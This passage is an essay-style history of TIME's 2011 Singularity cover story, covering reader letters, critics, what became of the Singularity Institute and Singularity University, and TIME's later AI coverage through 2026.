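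The Independent also reported a disagreement within the movement that Grossman leaves unexplained. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the Summit, contrasted Kurzweil's "kinder, gentler singularity", a future much like the present but without disease or scarcity, with Vinge's view that nothing can be predicted once something ten times as clever as people exists. Goertzel leaned towards Vinge, and he thought Kurzweil and some others played down the uncertainty of creating such a thing. The division was familiar inside the movement, since Yudkowsky had given a talk at the 2007 Summit on the "three major schools of thought" about the Singularity. It matters to the TIME story because nobody can promise immortality in a future that nobody can foresee. Grossman notices this conflict but treats it as a trait of Kurzweil's, writing that the future beyond the Singularity is unknowable by definition,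 "but Kurzweil is teeming with theories about it".

On 11 January 2011, a month before the TIME story, the American public radio programme All Things Considered broadcast a short report on the Singularity that included interviews with Yudkowsky and others from the Institute. NPR's report opened with HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, discussed the report in a thread titled *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (arundelo, 2011). One found it more pessimistic than other recent coverage, "but not unrealistically so". Another thought it took the idea more seriously than earlier journalists had, but winced because Yudkowsky's only quotation included the phrase "intergalactic civilization".

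A third reader complained that NPR had argued from fiction, and had quoted *The Terminator* just before remarking that people at the Institute hate such references. Because NPR led with the danger, its listeners heard that AI might be a threat, which TIME's readers barely did. The drawback was that the films also gave them the image of a hostile machine that the Institute was trying to dispel.

### Kurzweil's case against bans

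In TIME, Kurzweil says that trying to put off the Singularity by banning technologies is impossible, unethical and probably dangerous. He argues that a ban would require a totalitarian system and would fail anyway. It would drive the work underground, where the responsible scientists "who we're counting on to create the defenses" would lack easy access to the tools. Grossman doesn't explain why Kurzweil calls a ban unethical or include anyone's reply to the argument. Kurzweil presumably meant that a ban would deprive people of cures and longer lives.

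The Institute agreed with some of this in 2010. Ten years earlier, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed worldwide restrictions on dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it.

They would have found the point about defences harder to accept. It works well for genetic engineering, where a malicious person might make a virus and other people could make a vaccine. But it assumes that the threat comes from irresponsible people and that responsible ones have time to respond. The Institute feared that responsible scientists would build the dangerous machine by mistake, and that it would outpace anyone trying to contain it. In that case, giving those scientists better tools might make the danger arrive sooner.

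Whether a ban would drive the work underground depends on how small a secret project can be. The largest AI models need data centres full of specialised chips and large power supplies, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for them without searching every building. Governments already restrict uranium enrichment without becoming totalitarian, although chips have far more innocent uses than centrifuges do. But the growth in computing that Kurzweil projects supports his argument in the long run. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a project that needs $1 billion of computing today will need about $1 million in 15 years. Controls on large projects might therefore work for a time but not permanently. Kurzweil's argument is weakest against such temporary controls, because it is aimed at a complete and permanent ban.

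### What became of the three bodies

The Singularity Institute sold the Summit within two years of the cover story. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the conference and would expand it. The Institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a friendly AI team and said it would now spend much more of its money on research. MIRI's archive of Summit talks ends with 2012.

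The sale also required the Institute to change its name, so that people would stop confusing it with the University. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said researchers had told it they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Two years earlier, a LessWrong reader discussing the NPR report had made a similar point, that a charity that wanted academics to take it seriously should not have put "Singularity" in its name.

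MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum. Its position has hardened since 2010, when it declined to predict how an intelligence explosion would turn out and doubted that a treaty could work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. MIRI now puts most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligence, the kind of ban that Kurzweil called impossible.

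Singularity University, by contrast, moved towards business. It began converting itself into a private company in 2012, and in March 2019 it announced that it had bought Futurism, a digital media company with an audience of about ten million (Singularity University, 2019). It kept the word "Singularity" in its name after MIRI had dropped it, and its main business has been courses and events for executives.

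## How readers and critics responded, and what followed

### Ten letters to the editor

In March 2011 TIME printed ten letters about the cover story, collected in *Of Humans and Humanity* (2011). Six of the ten writers lived outside the United States. Only one letter was hopeful. The editors chose the letters, so the selection shows which objections they thought worth printing but is weak evidence of how readers divided.

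Two readers wrote about the environment. James Zaremski of New Jersey expected people to ruin their habitat before Kurzweil's "little utopia" arrived, and wanted the talent spent on saving the planet. Stuart Smith of New York accepted the forecasts but asked what would happen to an already strained Earth if farming and conservation improved more slowly than computers. Smith's is one of the better objections because it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's forecasts being wrong. The strain would build up slowly, though. Roughly 140 million people were born in 2011 and 55 million died, so if nobody had died, the population would have grown by about 2%, close to the rate of the late 1960s. But the growth would not stop unless people had far fewer children.

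Three more readers based their objections on emotions or the soul. Andrea Cronin of Massachusetts did not want to give up her spirit to preserve her self. Chris Malan of South Africa wrote that people are not their brains and sometimes know things without having learned them. Richard Coburn, writing from Germany, complained that Grossman never mentions morality, love or empathy. He was partly mistaken, since Grossman says in passing that a human-level machine would make ethical decisions.

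Paddy Mcevoy of Dublin had a narrower complaint. He found the evidence for Moore's law compelling but saw none that computing power would ever turn into "consciousness, self-awareness, creativity and vision". He was right that Grossman offers little to connect computing power to these qualities. He also grouped creativity with consciousness, but the two now have to be considered separately, because machines write books and prove theorems while there is no agreed test for whether they are conscious.

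Claudia Abbate of Milan thought TIME should not cover "this nonsense as if it were truth". But Grossman had called the Singularity a hypothesis, and near the end he acknowledged that Kurzweil's ideas might one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland. Her complaint applies better to how TIME presented the article than to the article itself. On the contents page of its Asian edition, the magazine told readers without qualification that "we're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge".

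The other three letters fit no group. Brent Record of South Africa noted that Henry Markram wanted ten years to build a human brain, while his own mother had built one in nine months during the Second World War. Elena van Lieshout of Illinois asked for the Singularity to wait until she was dead, because she liked doing her own living, mistakes included. Joe Thomson of Scotland was hopeful, and imagined that a superintelligent computer might cure greed, poverty, disease and religion.

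None of the ten letters mentions that people might lose control of the machines. Van Lieshout comes closest, but the danger she has in mind is idleness. Thomson supposes that somebody could "program some humility" into the computer, which is roughly what the Singularity Institute hoped to do but did not know how to do. Ten selected letters are weak evidence of what three million readers thought, but they are what one would expect from an article that gave so little space to the danger of losing control.

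### Enthusiasts and the wider press

People already interested in the Singularity were mostly delighted with the article. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the coverage "prominent and generally favorable" and found Grossman's survey of the idea very informative. The LessWrong thread *Time Magazine has an article about the Singularity* opened by calling it "surprisingly positive" and singled out the passage about the intellectual gag reflex.

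One commenter there called the article "almost too positive". The commenter wrote that there were worthwhile objections to Kurzweil, but that Grossman had mostly picked the sillier ones, such as that a computer could never be truly intelligent or that the whole idea sounds like the Rapture. This is a little hard on Grossman, who also reported Dennis Bray's argument about the complexity of cells, but it is fair about his treatment of Good's argument, since he never questions its weakest step. The same commenter was glad to see friendly AI mentioned in a serious magazine but regretted the cover. Another was surprised that Grossman mentioned Singularitarians who disagree with Kurzweil without explaining how their views differed.

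The sharpest technical point was about chips. In the mid-2000s manufacturers stopped being able to make single processors much faster and began putting several on each chip. A program gains from the extra processors only if its work divides into parts that can run at the same time. One commenter thought Grossman was unaware of the change, and another wondered how serious a problem it was for Kurzweil's predicted dates. It might have been very serious, because a curve of total computing per dollar does not show whether programs can use that computing. But neural networks turned out to suit parallel hardware unusually well, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate thousands of the entries at once.

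Someone in the thread also linked to a TIME video called "When Robots Attack! Should We Fear a Singularity?" So the magazine did raise the question of danger separately, under a joking title.

General-interest outlets treated the cover itself as an event. In Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, a correspondent who had reported on Singularity conferences for years was "mildly startled" to see the headline in an airport. He joked that a topic on the cover of TIME must be mainstream, unless it had jumped the shark. Big Think's *The Singularity Is Near* also took the cover as a sign that the topic was mainstream, but without joking, and used it to promote a video of Kurzweil. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the article to five "incredible predictions", covering immortality, raising the dead and filling the universe with intelligence. It mentioned the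 danger only at the end of the second prediction, as "another option" in which the robots turn on people "in a Terminator-style twist", so someone who read only this summary would have taken the risk for a film reference.

### Three critics

The first substantial criticism appeared the day Grossman's article went online. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) granted that Grossman was articulate and had brought the idea to a general audience. But the critic found nothing new in the article for anyone who had been paying attention, and considered it another of thousands of interviews with Kurzweil. The critic also objected that Grossman had not consulted more than one scholar in the field and had not explored the pessimists' view, and suggested this was probably because that view was frightening and the article was meant to inspire.

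The complaint that the article lacked novelty is strange, since it was an introduction for millions of people who had never heard of the subject. The complaint about sources is stronger, though overstated, since Grossman also reports the views of Aubrey de Grey and Bray, who are biologists, and Markram, who was simulating a brain. Nobody in the article works on AI safety, and hardly anybody in it is independent of Kurzweil on when intelligent machines will arrive. The complaint that pessimists are missing is correct. The Next Web's critic, who had studied the Singularity as a young journalist, tried to fill that gap, but attributed to Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, a fear of machines that would enslave people and use their brains for computation, and told readers to think of *The Matrix*. That was not the argument the Institute had published.

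The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on the social effects of genetic technology, attacked the subject rather than the reporting. It called the Singularity scientific speculation mixed with doomsday fantasies and "spiced with dreams of immortality", and Kurzweil "an absolute master of publicity". It objected that so much effort and money was going into a mere prediction instead of "the salient issues that affect us at present". This argument is strongest when applied to attention, because a weekly magazine has only about fifty covers a year, and reading about 2045 takes time that readers could spend learning how companies already use genetic tests.

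Grossman answered such criticism in advance in his closing paragraphs, writing that even if the Singularitarians were "dead wrong about the future", they were right to take the long view. The same defence could be made of any forecaster. A better one is that some problems take decades to solve, so people have to start on them before they are pressing. This argument is strong for the control of AI, which in 2011 was a distant worry that perhaps a few dozen people studied, but much weaker for immortality, which TIME put on its cover and which is still a distant prospect.

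A Catholic columnist challenged the article's premise in Catholic News Agency's *Of human value*, and described being "chilled" by it, especially by Grossman's line that death will lose its sting, which adapts a verse of St Paul's about the resurrection. The columnist also made a philosophical argument that does not depend on the theology, which is that Kurzweil confuses human thinking with what computers do. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the columnist argued, the computer "worked until its work was finished", and only Kasparov was competing or knew that he had lost.

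This account of Deep Blue seems accurate, but it doesn't help us judge the forecasts, because Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. If a machine can do the work of a scientist or a general, the effects on everyone else are much the same whether or not the machine is conscious. The columnist also concludes that "no invention will be greater than its inventor", but Deep Blue disproves this at least for chess, since none of the engineers who built it could have beaten it.

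The argument is far more damaging to the promise on the cover. Kurzweil hopes that people will survive by moving their minds into computers. If the columnist is right that a computer running a copy of somebody's mind only computes, the copy would talk like the dead person and have the same childhood memories, but it would not be conscious, and the person would not have survived. Grossman saw the problem. The Next Web quotes him asking whether he would still be himself if he scanned his consciousness into a computer, a question he left open but the headline writer treated as settled.

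### What Grossman did next

A year after the cover, in March 2012, Grossman interviewed Kurzweil on stage at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. The archived programme, SXSW's *Interactive Keynote Live Stream* (2012), lists the session as "Expanding Our Intelligence Without Limit". TIME reminded readers in a post that the two had last worked together on the cover story, so the article very likely led to the invitation.

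The novelist William Hertling published notes on the conversation in *Expanding Our Intelligence Without Limit*. According to these notes, which paraphrase the exchange, Grossman pressed Kurzweil on points his article had covered only briefly. He asked how confident anyone could be that an intelligence greater than ours would want to be helpful. Kurzweil replied that every technology since fire has brought promise and peril, and that the conflict would be less "us vs. them" than "us vs. us", since people would use the new tools in their existing quarrels.

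That reply replaces a question about what machines would want with one about what people would do with them. This is justified only if people and machines have merged by the time the machines are dangerous. Kurzweil's own timetable puts human-level machines in 2029 and the merger in the 2030s, so for some years such machines would be separate from people.

Grossman then asked whether governments should regulate more actively. Kurzweil said they should not, because conflicts come from governments, and that people like those in the audience should do the regulating. He gave the example of Wikipedia, whose protest that January had helped to stop SOPA, an American bill against online piracy. Such a protest can stop a bill whose text is public, but it is less clear how a festival audience would find out what a company was building, let alone stop it.

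Two other questions drew on criticism published since the cover. Grossman raised Paul Allen's essay and asked what would happen if the exponential trend stalled. Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused the end of Moore's law with the end of all growth in computing. He did not answer Allen's main objection, which was about software. Grossman also asked whether the benefits would reach "the 99%", a phrase the Occupy protests had made famous a few months earlier. Kurzweil pointed to mobile phones, which had been a status symbol of the elite twenty years before and which everyone now had. The comparison is less reassuring for treatments for ageing, because most people of 75 would not live long enough to benefit if a cheap treatment took twenty years to arrive.

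TIME's recap, *Inside the Kurzweil SXSW keynote on infinite mind power* (2012), described the festival as "a bubble of optimism", and Grossman seems to have tried to temper that optimism.

Grossman returned to the same subjects twice in 2013. He and Harry McCracken wrote the cover story "Can Google Solve Death?", whose selling point, according to Adweek's *TIME Cover*, was a rare interview with Larry Page about a new initiative to fight ageing. His "The Next Age of Reason" appeared that October in a special issue on genius. Its entry on a site that archives Kurzweil's press coverage, *The next age of reason* (2013), says it "mirrors" the 2011 article.

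The World Science Fiction Convention gave Grossman its award for best new writer in 2011, the year of the Kurzweil cover. By 2016 he had "at last quit his magazine job to write full time", according to Sicha (2024), in *Lev Grossman Takes His Time*, a profile in New York magazine. Locus lists two children's novels, *The Silver Arrow* (2020) and *The Golden Swift* (2022), and an Arthurian novel, *The Bright Sword* (2024). He moved to Sydney in 2022.

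Grossman appears to have said little in public about AI since then, except in a tweet from about 2023, quoted in Literary Hub's *Authors of different genres react to the AI threat*. He found it hard to envision a future in which AI had not captured "the lion's share of the literary marketplace" within ten to fifteen years, "on our present course". In 2011 he had named writing books as one of the things a human-level machine would do. In the tweet he gives that a rough date, between 2033 and 2038, and applies it to his own livelihood. He doesn't say what he now thinks of Kurzweil or of the danger.

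### Did the article change anything?

The letters and reviews responded to the article, the SXSW interview probably followed from it, and "The Next Age of Reason" largely repeated it. Longform, which collected recommended magazine journalism, kept Grossman's article in its archive. There is little evidence of other effects. Big Think said soon after the cover appeared that Kurzweil's theories "have entered the mainstream", but it based this only on the cover, so the remark can't show that the cover changed anyone's mind.

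The word went mainstream fifteen years later. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, reports in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had all said during 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that they had been operating on that basis since 1 January. Kahn traces the term to Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Clark also quoted Vinge in a talk to the International Monetary Fund. This is what one would expect if TIME had publicised the idea without adding to it. The story could still have had a less visible influence, because few people remember the magazine where they first read a word, and fewer cite it.

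They also mean something milder by "the Singularity" than Grossman, who described a rupture in human history. Kahn defines it as the point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. His evidence includes a doubling of the number of companies formed through one of Stripe's products, which falls far short of such a rupture.

### TIME's coverage since 2023

TIME now writes about AI in a very different tone, but each stage of the change has a more recent cause than Grossman's 2011 article. Jacobs (2023) writes in *From the Editor* that generative AI first appeared on the cover in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next month the magazine published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grossman had left out of his story. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models and wrote that everyone on Earth would otherwise probably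 die. He was responding to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little.

By September 2025, reporters were covering the possible loss of control over AI as an ordinary subject. *Beyond human control* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a simulation in Paris in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers explored how a race to build AGI might affect international politics. TIME then named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025, and in February 2026 it ran a cover called "The People vs. AI". Explaining that cover, editor in chief Sam Jacobs wrote that the magazine had noticed an "enthusiasm gap" between the industry and the American public. The people in the story included nurses, filmmakers, a Texas pastor, and the parents of a child who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. Their complaints were about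 work, families and data centres, and had little to do with superintelligence.

TIME's September 2026 cover was about alarm inside the AI industry. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as NPR reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). On 9 September TIME published an interview with him, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), and an essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), which described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. The cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), followed six days later. The Greek news site LiFO covered it in *«Πόσο επικίνδυνο είσαι»* ("How dangerous are you", 2026).

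TIME also had a commercial reason for so much coverage. In a staff memo that August, TIME (2026) said it aspired to lead in reporting how AI is remaking the world, whereas in 2011 the Singularity had been one cover among many. The magazine promised new correspondents, a newsletter five days a week and a leadership forum in Washington.

Complaints about TIME have also shifted since Abbate accused the magazine of presenting a utopian fantasy as fact. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, called the September cover alarmism and accused TIME of hiding funding ties behind the push for new regulations. Coxon did resign and the breaches Bengio wrote about did happen, regardless of who paid for the reporting, though readers are entitled to know who pays for journalism.
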